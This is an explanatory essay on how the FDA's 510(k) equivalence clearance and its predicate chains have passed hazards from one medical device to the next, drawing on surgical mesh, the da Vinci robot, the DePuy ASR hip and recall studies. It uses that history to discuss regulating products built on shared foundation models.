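# What medical device clearance by equivalence shows about regulating products built on shared foundation models

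## How equivalence clearance works and what a shared model is

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medical device seldom has to prove from scratch that the device is safe and that it works. Usually it has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the comparison and, if it agrees, issues a 510(k) clearance, named after the section of the statute that requires companies to notify the agency before they start selling. The cleared device can then serve as a predicate for later devices, and the resulting series of clearances, called a predicate chain, can go back decades.

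Most devices that need review before sale reach the market through equivalence clearance. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a defence of the system, put the share at about 98%. The share is almost as high for devices that contain artificial intelligence. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of such devices up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances.

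Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and clinical software on large AI models that other organisations trained, and a fault in one model can appear in many of the products built on it. Device clearance also offers a long record of this problem in medicine. Since 1976, FDA reviewers have assessed finished devices one at a time, while devices have continued to borrow designs and parts from one another.

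### Why older devices became the yardstick

Until 1976 the FDA had no control over which new medical devices went on sale. A 1938 statute let it act against mislabelled or adulterated devices but required advance approval only for drugs, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, came on the market in 1970. Alarming numbers of users had unplanned pregnancies and serious infections, and a few died. Pacemakers, artificial heart valves and catheters also caused concern. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May 1976.

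The new law required proof of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices, but doctors could not do without the many devices already in use while the FDA examined each type. Congress therefore let existing devices stay on sale until the agency demanded proof. As a result, a firm could keep selling an old pacemaker without review, while a rival with a nearly identical new one would face the full approval process. The equivalence route was meant to solve this problem. In 1982 the FDA's commissioner described it as a way for firms to market "me-too versions of pre-1976 devices", so that no firm would have a long monopoly just because it was first.

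The devices of 1976 became the standard for comparison because they were already on the market, not because they had served patients well.

Congress expected the exception to shrink as the FDA worked through the older high-risk devices, but the agency could not keep up. A House subcommittee heard in 1987 that a full approval took FDA reviewers 1,200 hours on average and an equivalence review took 20. A 1983 House report found that nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 high-risk devices introduced since 1976 had reached the market as equivalents, and in 1990 the House still put the share among new high-risk devices at 80%. Congress tightened the rules for risky devices that year, but by then equivalence had long been the usual route to market.

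### Three classes, three routes

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by how much control the FDA needs to have reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to all devices, under which the maker registers with the FDA, lists its products, keeps records and follows good manufacturing practice. Most need no review before sale. Class II devices, which include most imaging equipment, also need special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices sustain life, matter greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the FDA does not know enough to write adequate controls for them.

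The comparison with a predicate matters so much because, by statute, a device of a type new since 1976 starts in class III, however harmless it is. It stays there unless the FDA finds it equivalent to a predicate, in which case it moves into the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. A 510(k) clearance therefore both permits sale and determines how strictly the FDA will regulate the device afterwards.

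Class III devices usually go through premarket approval, which requires the company to supply evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness. A device of low or moderate risk that resembles something already on sale goes through 510(k). A novel device with nothing to resemble would remain in class III even if it were low-risk, so since 1997 De Novo classification has provided a way out. The FDA reviews the device on its own merits and creates a category for it, with appropriate controls. Since 2012, companies have been able to request this without first failing an equivalence review.

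A De Novo device can then be a predicate, and later devices are often cleared in the category it created. Alshahrani found 40 De Novo grants on the AI list. The FDA later issued 181 clearances under the product codes that 22 of them created (a product code is the FDA's label for a narrow type of device). The count is based on shared codes, so it shows how many devices were later cleared in the new categories, but not which predicate each one named.

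### The decision steps

A company files its 510(k) at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device. The file describes the new device, including its design, materials, energy source and software, and gives the proposed label. It gives the same details for the predicate, ideally side by side in a table, and adds test results where the differences make them necessary. FDA reviewers then work through a flowchart with five decision points, which the agency first drew up in 1986 and revised in the guidance document *The 510(k) Program* (FDA, 2014).

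First, reviewers check that the predicate is legally on the market. A device qualifies if it was on sale before 28 May 1976 and does not require premarket approval, if the FDA has moved its type down from class III, or if it has its own clearance. The law excludes a device that the FDA took off the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded. Reviewers do not otherwise consider at this step how patients have fared with the predicate.

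Intended use, which comes second, means the general purpose of a device. It is broader than the indications for use, which name the particular disease and patients. A new device can therefore name a disease that the predicate's label did not mention and still have the same intended use, as long as the change raises no safety or effectiveness issue that makes the predicate useless as a comparison. The FDA gives an example of a change that does raise such an issue. A surgical tool is cleared for destroying heart tissue, and its maker wants to offer it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The tool is much the same, but the treatment takes an extensive, maze-like pattern of scars, which adds risks to the heart and the tissue around it. Only a clinical study can show whether patients get better. About a tenth of all refusals are for a new intended use.

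Reviewers next compare the new device's technological characteristics with the predicate's. If they are the same, the review ends with a finding of equivalence. The review continues if they differ, as they commonly do, in material, design, energy source or some other significant feature.

At the fourth decision point, reviewers ask whether those differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA means questions that did not apply to the predicate and that pose a significant concern for the new device. If a laser replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos, for example, heat becomes a new concern, so the device is not equivalent. If a knee implant gets a different coating, reviewers still need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant holds. The answers may be quite different, and even worse, but reviewers assess them at the next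 step. The FDA rarely refuses a device at the fourth decision point.

The fifth has two parts. Reviewers first decide whether the company's test methods are acceptable, and then whether the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. They start with a written description and move on only as needed to laboratory bench tests, then animal or tissue-compatibility studies, and finally tests in patients. In 2014 the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of the 510(k) files it reviewed. This is partly a legal duty, because under provisions that Congress first enacted in 1997, the agency may request only the minimum information necessary to decide on equivalence.

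The review ends with an order. If it is favourable, the device can be sold in the predicate's class and can serve as a predicate itself. If reviewers refuse because the device has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the company must seek premarket approval or, where the risk allows, De Novo classification. If the only problem was insufficient data, the company can file again with more. The standard for clearance is relative to the predicate. The FDA illustrates the fifth step with blood glucose meters. The company measures the new meter's accuracy against a laboratory instrument, and the meter passes if its accuracy is equivalent to the old one's.

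### Several predicates, and reference devices

A company may name more than one predicate, and it may also refer to a device that is not a predicate. Suppose a company has designed a stick-on patch that records the heart's rhythm for two weeks. It names two other rhythm-recording patches as predicates. Patch A is the closest match overall, so it becomes the primary predicate. Patch B, unlike patch A, sends its recordings to a phone, as the new patch does.

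The new patch also has an adhesive that neither predicate has. At the third point, reviewers would count this as a real difference in technology. At the fourth, they would find that it raises only familiar questions: whether the adhesive irritates the skin and whether the patch stays on. To answer them, the company points to a glucose sensor already on the market that uses the same adhesive and that people with diabetes wear on the skin for two weeks. The sensor cannot be a predicate because its intended use, measuring glucose, is different, but it can be a reference device. At the fifth point, the company may then test its own patch with the methods the sensor's maker used to test the adhesive.

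The FDA forbids a "split predicate", so the patch company may not take its intended use from patch A and match its technology to the glucose sensor. It must use a single predicate for the first four decision points. A device can still be cleared with a combination of features that no earlier device had, and that combination has no record even if patch A and patch B each have one. For example, the FDA accepts a bedside monitor that joins several cleared measurements, on the assumption that they do not interfere with one another. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) reviewed the literature and reported that most academics trust the comparison with a single predicate in most cases, but that many doubt whether several predicates together give the same assurance.

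### What a clearance establishes

The best-known court ruling on what a clearance means arose from a pacemaker failure. In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. At the end of November the agency found the lead equivalent to devices from before 1976. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with that lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed on 30 December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

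When Lohr sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that federal law barred the claim. The 1976 Medical Device Amendments (MDA) forbid states to impose requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and Medtronic said the finding of equivalence amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design. The Supreme Court disagreed. Quoting the Eleventh Circuit, it said the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and it reasoned that if the older device is dangerous, its equivalent may be too. It also observed that the lead's design had "never been formally reviewed under the MDA for safety or efficacy". The FDA had told Medtronic that its clearance letter did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

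The remark about safety was part of the justices' reasoning on whether Lohr could sue, but it still had consequences. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which concerned a catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the Supreme Court held that federal law bars patients' claims challenging the safety of the design. Premarket approval, the stricter route, therefore gives a company legal protection that the lead's clearance did not provide.

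*Lohr* also concerned a device cleared in 1982, before Congress wrote the definition of substantial equivalence into the statute in 1990. That definition requires a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, so "equivalence, not safety" oversimplifies the test. The Eleventh Circuit nevertheless wrote in a later case that the FDA looks only at equivalence, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective the grandfathered device happens to be".

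The risk of a new device equals the risk of its predicate plus the difference between the two. FDA reviewers examine the difference, sometimes in great detail. For the predicate's own risk they rely, at least in part, on the agency's earlier judgement that devices of that type are safe enough under the controls that apply to them. If that judgement was sound, the conclusion about the new device is sound too. But if it rested on another comparison, or if nobody ever made it for the first device in the chain, even a flawless review of the difference leaves the total risk unknown. Lefkovich and Rothenberg similarly say that equivalence supports the conclusion that a device brings in no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, but that a flaw in the predicate may carry over.

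A second limit concerns the use for which a device is reviewed. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), most of them FDA scientists writing in their own names, explain that reviewers judge a device for the use stated on its label, and that many imaging products have very general labels, such as producing images of the whole body. Makers of those products generally do not have to show how well the images serve any one diagnostic task. The paper describes a study in which three readers compared ordinary CT scans with scans that used less radiation and AI reconstruction. The readers rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on them, compared with 159 on the ordinary scans. Because the study changed the dose and the software together, it cannot show which caused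 the readers to miss more tumours. It does show that images can get good ratings for quality and still serve a particular task poorly.

### What the FDA answers

In its statement *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA defends the process as a thorough review of safety and performance data. It reports that the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. Since 1976 the agency has barred 1,758 devices from further use as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012, by moving device types into class III after their safety records raised concerns. The statement also reports that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a Class I or Class II recall.

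Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious and means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. A Class III recall concerns a fault that is unlikely to hurt anyone. A repair or software fix on site can count as a recall, so recalled devices do not always go back to the factory.

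The page count is evidence that the FDA no longer does the 20-hour reviews of 1982. But it measures effort, and most of that effort still goes into comparing devices with their predicates. The barred predicates show that the FDA can break a chain of predicates, but it does so after a problem is known, and for a whole type of device at a time.

The recall figure is harder to interpret because it is a yearly rate and devices stay in use for many years. If 2% of devices were recalled each year, independently of one another, about 18% would have had at least one recall after ten years. That is an upper bound, since the FDA's figure is below 2% and some devices are recalled more than once. Recall rates also don't show which route to market is better. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from the professional society for regulatory affairs staff, reports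 a *JAMA* study that found serious recalls for more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade. Those devices are the most dangerous to begin with, so their recall rate doesn't support equivalence, but it does give reason to doubt that proposals to replace the equivalence test with direct proof of safety would remove the need to watch devices after sale.

### Foundation models and the products built on them

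A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, typically enormous quantities of text, images or both, without a single final use in mind. The models behind general chatbots are familiar examples. The organisation that trains the model is the upstream developer. Other companies, or other teams in the same company, then adapt it to particular jobs, for example by training it further on examples from their own field, giving it standing instructions, connecting it to a database, or restricting what users can do with it. The result is a downstream product. The same model can underlie separate tools for drafting radiology reports, answering insurance queries and summarising contracts.

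If a company offers its downstream product for a medical purpose, the product may be a medical device, and the company then needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The agency reviews the finished device, meaning the complete product as sold for that use, and considers the parts only as parts of that device. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA says that companies must often identify the exact chemical formulation of a material that touches the patient, but that the agency does not clear or approve materials. A plastic therefore has no clearance of its own that carries over from one product to the next, and each maker has to account for it again.

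A foundation model resembles the plastic in that respect, but it is much less well defined. A supplier can specify a polymer and test a batch against the specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for everything a general model will do when a doctor types something unexpected into it. The downstream company often cannot see the training data, and the upstream developer may know little about the hospital ward where its model is used.

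### Two ways to share a hazard

Products can share a hazard by ancestry or by component, and the two work differently.

Devices in a predicate chain can share a hazard by ancestry, even if the later device contains no part from the earlier one. The later device inherits a design feature, along with the assumption that somebody has already found that feature acceptable. Metal-on-metal hip implants are the standard example. Lefkovich and Rothenberg trace their failure in part to predicate creep, in which each clearance allows a small change from the previous device, until the newest device has little in common with the one the evidence supported.

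A hazard shared by component is in a part that several products contain. The invented heart patch and the glucose sensor, for example, use the same adhesive, but neither is the predicate of the other. If the supplier changes the formula and the adhesive begins to burn skin, both products hurt people in the same month, and a search through their predicate chains would find no link between them.

A published 510(k) summary must name the predicates on which the decision relied, so a researcher with patience can trace many chains backwards. None of the five decision points requires a list of other devices that contain the same part. Shared parts and copied designs also differ in how corrections spread. A supplier who corrects the adhesive corrects it for every customer who takes the new batch, but a manufacturer who corrects an old hip design doesn't correct the later designs that copied it.

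Two devices built on the same foundation model can share a fault, and comparing them may not reveal it. Suppose a model tends to drop the word "no" from long medical notes, so that "no sign of bleeding" becomes "sign of bleeding". The first company to use this model in a note-summarising device has to compare the device with an older product that works by other means. The new technology counts as a difference, and reviewers will want to know its effects. If the FDA clears the device anyway, a second company can build on the same model and name the first device as its predicate. The second device drops "no" about as often as the first, so the two are equivalent in that respect.

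Testing could still expose the missing words if the second company checks its summaries against what doctors wrote, as makers of glucose meters check their readings against a laboratory instrument, and uses notes long enough to trigger the error. The error rate would then be on file, but whether anyone acts on it depends on whether reviewers judge it on its own or against the predicate's rate. It also depends on whether anyone asks about the contract summariser and the insurance tool, which the FDA does not review.

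In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The paper also covers foundation models. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that it is not proposing policy and leaves open whether its current legal powers would cover the approaches discussed.

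In medicine and other fields where products share a foundation model, rules that apply only to finished products can catch a hazard that begins in the model only if tests of a single product reveal the hazard and someone then links it to all the other products built on the same model. Medical devices provide a test of both conditions, first with hazards that passed down predicate chains and then with parts that many manufacturers bought from one supplier.

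## How predicate chains pass hazards on

A hazard can pass down a predicate chain in two ways. The first is inheritance, where an early device has a flaw that nobody tested for, and reviewers accept later devices with the same flaw because they match the earlier one. The second is drift, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg call predicate creep, where reviewers find each small difference between a device and its predicate acceptable, but the differences add up.

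Both are hard to see from a single file because a 510(k) summary names only the immediate predicates. A few researchers have traced earlier predicates summary by summary until the records ran out, most thoroughly for surgical mesh.

### The family tree of surgical mesh

Surgical mesh is a thin sheet that surgeons implant to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia repair. Many meshes are plastic, and others are made from processed animal or human tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared under one product code for surgical mesh from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as public records allowed. Of the 77, 74 had named predicates. The resulting network contained 477 meshes and 771 links, each joining a device to one of its predicates.

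Most of the 74 new meshes named a single predicate, and none named more than seven. But they had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. The immediate predicates were on average only 4.5 years older than the new mesh. All 74 meshes descended from just 23 devices from before 1990, which in turn descended from six that were on sale before the 1976 law. Two of those six, Ethicon's Mersilene mesh and Prolene, have 183 and 120 descendants in the network.

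Zargar and Carr traced the predicate chains of 52 of the 74 meshes back to a device from before 1976. The other chains stopped at a device with no public record of its predicates.

They also looked for the evidence behind the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, so the FDA's website had nothing on their safety. Six had no summary in the database, although the law requires one. The other three had summaries that mentioned bench tests but gave no results and no patient data. FDA reviewers receive the full submission, so they may have seen evidence that the public summaries leave out, but nobody outside the agency can check what the later clearances rested on.

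Three of the predicates were later recalled for flaws in design or material that caused serious, irreversible harm: the Composix Kugel mesh and two versions of a mesh sold as Proceed. They had been on the market for three to five years when they were recalled, long enough to acquire 24, 13 and 10 descendants. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three, and five descended from all three. The recalled ancestor was on average only three generations back.

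Family trees of this size could produce a share of 16% even if companies were not careless in choosing predicates. The average new mesh had 39 ancestors, out of 400 devices that served as predicates in the network. If the 39 were drawn at random, about a quarter of the new meshes would have at least one of the three recalled devices among their ancestors. The comparison is rough, because a mesh from 2003 has had less time to have descendants than one from 1980.

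A mesh descended from a recalled mesh also does not necessarily share its flaw. If a company recalls a mesh because its plastic ring can snap, a descendant with no ring cannot fail that way. Zargar and Carr did not establish which features each descendant kept, and they acknowledge that the inheritance of flaws is difficult to quantify.

Their count of twelve new meshes that trace back to a withdrawn product is a minimum, because it covers only three recalled meshes. Their list of the ancestors with the most descendants includes a 1996 Boston Scientific product called Surgical Fabrics, which has 103. It has the same clearance number as the ProteGen sling, which left the market in the late 1990s and is not among the three recalled meshes.

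### Shared ancestors, different descendants

Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, tried to automate tracing predicates. Pai's software downloaded 78,000 summaries from the FDA's database and mapped the ancestry of 2,721 devices cleared in 2020. Those devices and their ancestors totaled 10,576. The software also scored how closely each device's description and indications for use matched those of its predicate, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical text).

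The average score changed little between 2003 and 2020, which Pai takes as a sign that the standard for equivalence had not changed. That may be right, but devices could still have drifted, because each one can resemble its immediate predicate as closely as devices did in 2003 while differing more and more from the first device in the chain.

Pai looked more closely at machines that give patients nitric oxide to breathe. Every such machine on the market descended from one device, which entered through De Novo classification and later had a Class II recall for a design flaw. One of its descendants was the immediate predicate of 11 others. All 11 share the recalled ancestor, but their scores against that predicate ran from 0.83 down to 0.08. Some of their descriptions nearly copy the predicate's, and one has almost nothing in common with it.

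Insulin pumps had drawn more complaints than any other type of device in the study, including over 600,000 about the devices themselves since 2006, and had been subject to eight Class I recalls. The recalled pumps had an average similarity score below 0.5 against pumps still on sale, and Pai suggests that current pumps may be safer as a result. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the sections that the software compared usually run to only 50 or 100 words each, and two pumps with the same faulty valve could be described quite differently. An investigator can use a map of this kind to choose which devices to examine after a recall, but not as a substitute for examining them.

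### Transvaginal mesh, 1996 to 2019

In pelvic organ prolapse, the tissue that holds up the bladder, womb or bowel weakens, and the organ drops into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with stitches alone (native tissue repair) or add mesh. According to the FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019), a briefing for an advisory panel, surgeons had used mesh for abdominal hernias since the 1950s. In the 1970s gynaecologists began to put hernia mesh into prolapse patients through the abdomen, and in the 1990s through the vagina, cutting the sheets to shape themselves. Manufacturers then began to design mesh products for these procedures.

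In November 1996 the FDA cleared the ProteGen sling, the first mesh cleared for vaginal repair of prolapse. Its predicate was Mersilene, which *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes as a hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. The tests that reviewers asked for also came from hernia repair. FDA guidance of 1999 told companies to report how much pull and pressure a new mesh could take before it tore, but not how it stood up to repeated loading, and researchers then knew little about the forces in the pelvic floor. A mesh could pass those tests and still do damage in the vagina, most often by eroding through the surrounding tissue.

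ProteGen soon left the market, but the clearances that followed it stayed in force. The first mesh pre-cut for prolapse arrived in 2002, and the first kits with insertion tools arrived in 2004. Between 2002 and 2013, the FDA cleared more than 100 submissions for prolapse meshes. The companies submitted no original clinical studies, though some later submissions cited others' published studies.

Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 devices back to Mersilene and ProteGen and found that none had a clinical trial in its file when it was cleared. Where randomised trials of a product were later published, the first appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case after 14 years.

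Doctors and patients noticed problems with surgical mesh before the FDA did. From 2005 the agency received injury reports and heard concerns from clinicians and the public, and in 2006 a journal article described new kinds of complication. In 2008 the FDA searched its database and found more than 1,000 injury reports from the previous three years, covering mesh for both prolapse and urinary incontinence. They described erosion, infection, pain, scarring and recurring prolapse. The FDA issued its first public warning that October, 12 years after it cleared ProteGen.

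A second search found another 2,874 reports for 2008 to 2010. In July 2011 the agency withdrew its earlier assurance that serious complications were rare, and added that mesh might be no better than stitches for vaginal repair. In September an advisory panel agreed that these meshes belonged in class III.

In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to compare their mesh products with native tissue repair and to follow the patients for three years. It issued 131 orders to 34 manufacturers, most of which stopped selling the products instead. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of the orders in March 2017. Manufacturers had stopped distributing the device in 79 cases and had removed prolapse from the label in 26. Seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. Withdrawing a risky product protects future patients, but women who already had one of the 79 devices would not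 learn from its maker how it compared with surgery without mesh.

The agency proposed class III status in 2014 and made it final in January 2016, giving companies until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. By then Australia had removed the products from its market, and the United Kingdom paused their use that year. In February 2019 a second panel set the standard for approval: after three years, a mesh should work better than native tissue repair and be about as safe. On 16 April 2019 the FDA turned down applications for the last three products, two from Boston Scientific and one from Coloplast, and ordered both companies to stop selling them immediately. This was more than 22 years after the ProteGen clearance and ten and a half years after the first warning.

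Others had noticed the problem before it reached the courts. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) reported more than 100,000 lawsuits under way.

#### A class defined by use

The FDA's final action covered a whole class of devices, but the agency defined that class by use and not by shared predicates. ACOG (2025), the professional body for American obstetricians and gynaecologists, stresses that the 2019 order does not apply to slings for stress incontinence (leaking urine when coughing or exercising) or to prolapse mesh that surgeons place through the abdomen. These products share materials, and often earlier predicates, with the ones the FDA removed.

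There were good reasons to treat them differently. The 2011 panel thought the evidence for standard incontinence slings was sound, and the FDA reported in 2024 that newer, smaller slings had performed about as well as standard ones over three years. In hernia surgery, Kirkpatrick, Coccolini and colleagues (2024), in *Are Surgeons Going to Be Left Holding the Bag?*, cite a randomised trial in which hernias returned nearly twice as often after stitches alone as after mesh repair. They say most patients benefit greatly from the mesh, but complain that manufacturers can sell it without good evidence of safety. The material that served hernia patients well did harm elsewhere in the body, so Mersilene's success in hernias did not show how ProteGen would perform.

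The evidence against the prolapse products is also more mixed than the number of lawsuits suggests. The last manufacturers' three-year results, which the FDA reviewed in 2021 and 2022, showed that mesh and native tissue repair were similarly effective and safe. The agency still judged the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, because mesh carries a risk of erosion that native tissue repair does not. Most large database studies in the FDA's 2019 literature review found that about 5–6% of women needed another operation for a mesh complication within one to five years.

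An equivalence review would have had trouble reaching that judgement even with excellent data, because a new mesh passes if it erodes through tissue at the same rate as the old one. The 2019 panel compared mesh surgery with surgery that uses no mesh, and by that standard matching earlier devices was no longer enough.

### How a surgical robot grew out of a sponge and a freezing probe

Lefkovich and Rothenberg wanted a quicker way to find predicate creep than comparing each device's engineering with that of its predicates. When a new product code appears partway along a chain, the technology or the use has probably changed. Their example of drift is the da Vinci Si, a system of surgeon-controlled robotic arms that the FDA cleared in February 2009.

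They found 50 devices under 15 product codes. The oldest included forceps, a surgical sponge, instruments for keyhole surgery and probes that destroy tissue by freezing it. Later devices included ultrasonic shears and microwave devices for destroying tissue. These lines of predicates converged on a group of the manufacturer's own earlier devices, most of which had a code for computer-controlled surgical instruments. The Si combined all their functions.

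The sponge makes some sense in the chain because an early system from the same manufacturer included its own versions of many basic surgical tools, and the sponge was the predicate for one of them. But the Si itself is officially a type of endoscope, an instrument for looking inside the body, although surgeons use it to operate.

Companies made most of the large jumps in the chain through several predicates, some of which were themselves small advances towards the next device, rather than through split predicates, which the FDA now forbids. Lefkovich and Rothenberg point out that a company could exploit this by getting clearance for an intermediate device it never means to sell, just to have a predicate for the one it does. They offer no evidence that any company has done so.

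They could not tell whether the FDA or the manufacturer had chosen each code, or whether a code had changed for purely administrative reasons. They also did not test whether the creep was harmful, and they think some creep is necessary, because a system that cleared only identical devices would allow no improvement. The da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without what they call a major recall. Their table lists no Class I recalls, but it does list 24 Class II recalls for the Si and 43 for a 2005 model.

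Laboratory and clinical tests are supposed to keep small changes from accumulating into a dangerous one. A separate study of robotic surgery devices, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarise, found clinical data for only 19 clearances (7.3%) and no supporting data at all for 73 (27.9%). Such gaps matter because drift depends on what reviewers measure at each step and what they compare it with.

### The arithmetic of drift

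Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it detects 95 of every 100 people who have the disease. Its maker compares each new version with the one before, and reviewers accept a sensitivity up to 2 percentage points lower. Five successive versions could then pass with sensitivities of 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85%. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the original test misses 50 and the fifth new version misses 150, although each version misses only 20 more than the one before. After *n* new versions, sensitivity can fall by as much as 2*n* percentage points.

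US law does not set a 2-point allowance, but a statistical comparison has to tolerate some difference because no finite trial can prove that two sensitivities are exactly equal. Sensitivity can drift because the tolerance is measured from each new predicate. If every version had to come within 2 points of the original test, none could fall below 93%.

In a real chain, some versions may be better than the ones before them, whereas the example assumes that every version is worse. If each version were equally likely to be better or worse than the last, the chance of five declines in a row would be 1 in 32. In practice, a new version is probably more likely to be better than worse, because sensors and software improve and companies have commercial reasons to sell a more accurate product than their rivals'.

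New performance data also help. A company that tests its device against a laboratory standard, as makers of glucose meters do, has to report the device's accuracy as well as how it compares with the predicate. A reviewer who sees 87% can ask whether that is good enough for patients, even if the predicate's accuracy was only 89%. For some types of device, the FDA also sets a minimum performance as a special control, which stops the decline at that level whatever the predicate's score.

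Companies choose their own predicates, which has the opposite effect, because a weak predicate is easier to match than a strong one. The decline is also harder to notice because it is slow. If predicates were typically 4.5 years old, as they were among the meshes, five steps would take more than 20 years, and the reviewer of the last version would have no particular reason to look up the first. The same holds for diagnostic software, including the AI devices whose chains are now forming, since their makers often report sensitivity as a main result.

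### The DePuy ASR hip

The Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) was a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. Both of the surfaces that rubbed together were cobalt-chromium alloy, whereas in most artificial hips at least one is plastic or ceramic. Surgeons hoped that metal-on-metal joints would wear more slowly and dislocate less often, which mattered for younger patients who wanted to stay active. According to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*, surgeons worldwide implanted more than a million metal-on-metal hips of various makes.

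The ASR came in a resurfacing version, which covered the worn joint with metal and preserved more of the patient's bone, and a version for total hip replacement, the ASR XL. A 2013 paper by Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, summarised by Lefkovich and Rothenberg, traces the XL's clearance. The XL combined three features from three predicates. Each predicate had clinical trials or a history of safe use, but no earlier device had combined all three features, and the XL went on sale without a clinical trial of its own.

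This drift differs from the drift in the sensitivity example. The implant could fail because of how its three features worked together, even if the evidence for each was good. Reviewers had not overlooked a bad device earlier in the chain.

The joints wore badly, shedding tiny metal particles as their surfaces rubbed together. The particles inflamed the tissue around the hip and raised cobalt and chromium levels in the blood. Some patients had unexplained pain, but blood tests showed that a hip could be failing in someone without symptoms.

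National joint registries detected the problem first. They record the make of each hip that surgeons implant and each revision, an operation to replace a failed implant. *Framing the failure of medical implants* (Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates. DePuy introduced the resurfacing version of the ASR in 2003. In 2007 and 2008 the Australian registry reported unusually many revisions, and in 2009 the registry for England and Wales did too. Late that year the ASR came off the market in Australia and New Zealand. In 2010 the British regulator issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips, and in August DePuy withdrew the ASR worldwide.

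The registry raised the alarm about four years after the ASR hip was launched, but the implant was not off the market everywhere until three years later. Around 10,000 people in England and Wales had received one. After ten years, surgeons had replaced 44% of ASR hips, while NICE, Britain's guidance body, considers 5% or less acceptable.

DePuy's withdrawal of the ASR removed one product, and the FDA later acted on all metal-on-metal total hips. In May 2011 it ordered their makers to carry out follow-up studies, and in February 2016, five and a half years after the ASR withdrawal, it issued a final order requiring premarket approval for the hips. These hips had been in class III all along but, like many other high-risk devices, had reached the market as equivalents of earlier devices.

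The Australian registry could identify the ASR because it counted both the hips surgeons implanted and those they had to replace, and could compare one make with another. The FDA's mesh reports did not include the number of women who had received each product, so 1,000 reports could have reflected a dangerous product or a widely used one. According to Heneghan and colleagues, manufacturers, the FDA and professional bodies did not set up a registry for pelvic floor disorders until 2016, when most of the prolapse meshes had already left the market.

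## What recalls show about devices with recalled predicates

Hip implants have registries, but for most devices nobody counts both how many are in use and how many fail. Researchers have therefore used recalls to study whether hazards pass down predicate chains in general, not just in a few notorious products. They link the FDA's recall records to its 510(k) summaries and find that a device is more likely to be recalled if its predicate was, though there are several possible reasons for this.

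### Two studies in *JAMA*

On 10 January 2023, *JAMA* published two studies of devices with recalled predicates. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started with the 156 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

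They then followed the chains forwards. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates, supporting a total of 265 later clearances. Fifty of the 104 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. One recalled descendant was enough for an older device to count, so 48.1% is not the share of descendants that had such recalls.

Neither percentage measures extra risk, because a study that starts with recalled devices cannot show how often devices that were not recalled have recalled predicates. To estimate the risk, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices based on recalled predicates with devices based on a matched group of predicates. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

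Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. The rest were recalled later, so a ban on recalled predicates could not have blocked those clearances. The new devices could still have inherited flaws, since a company can copy a flaw before anyone discovers it.

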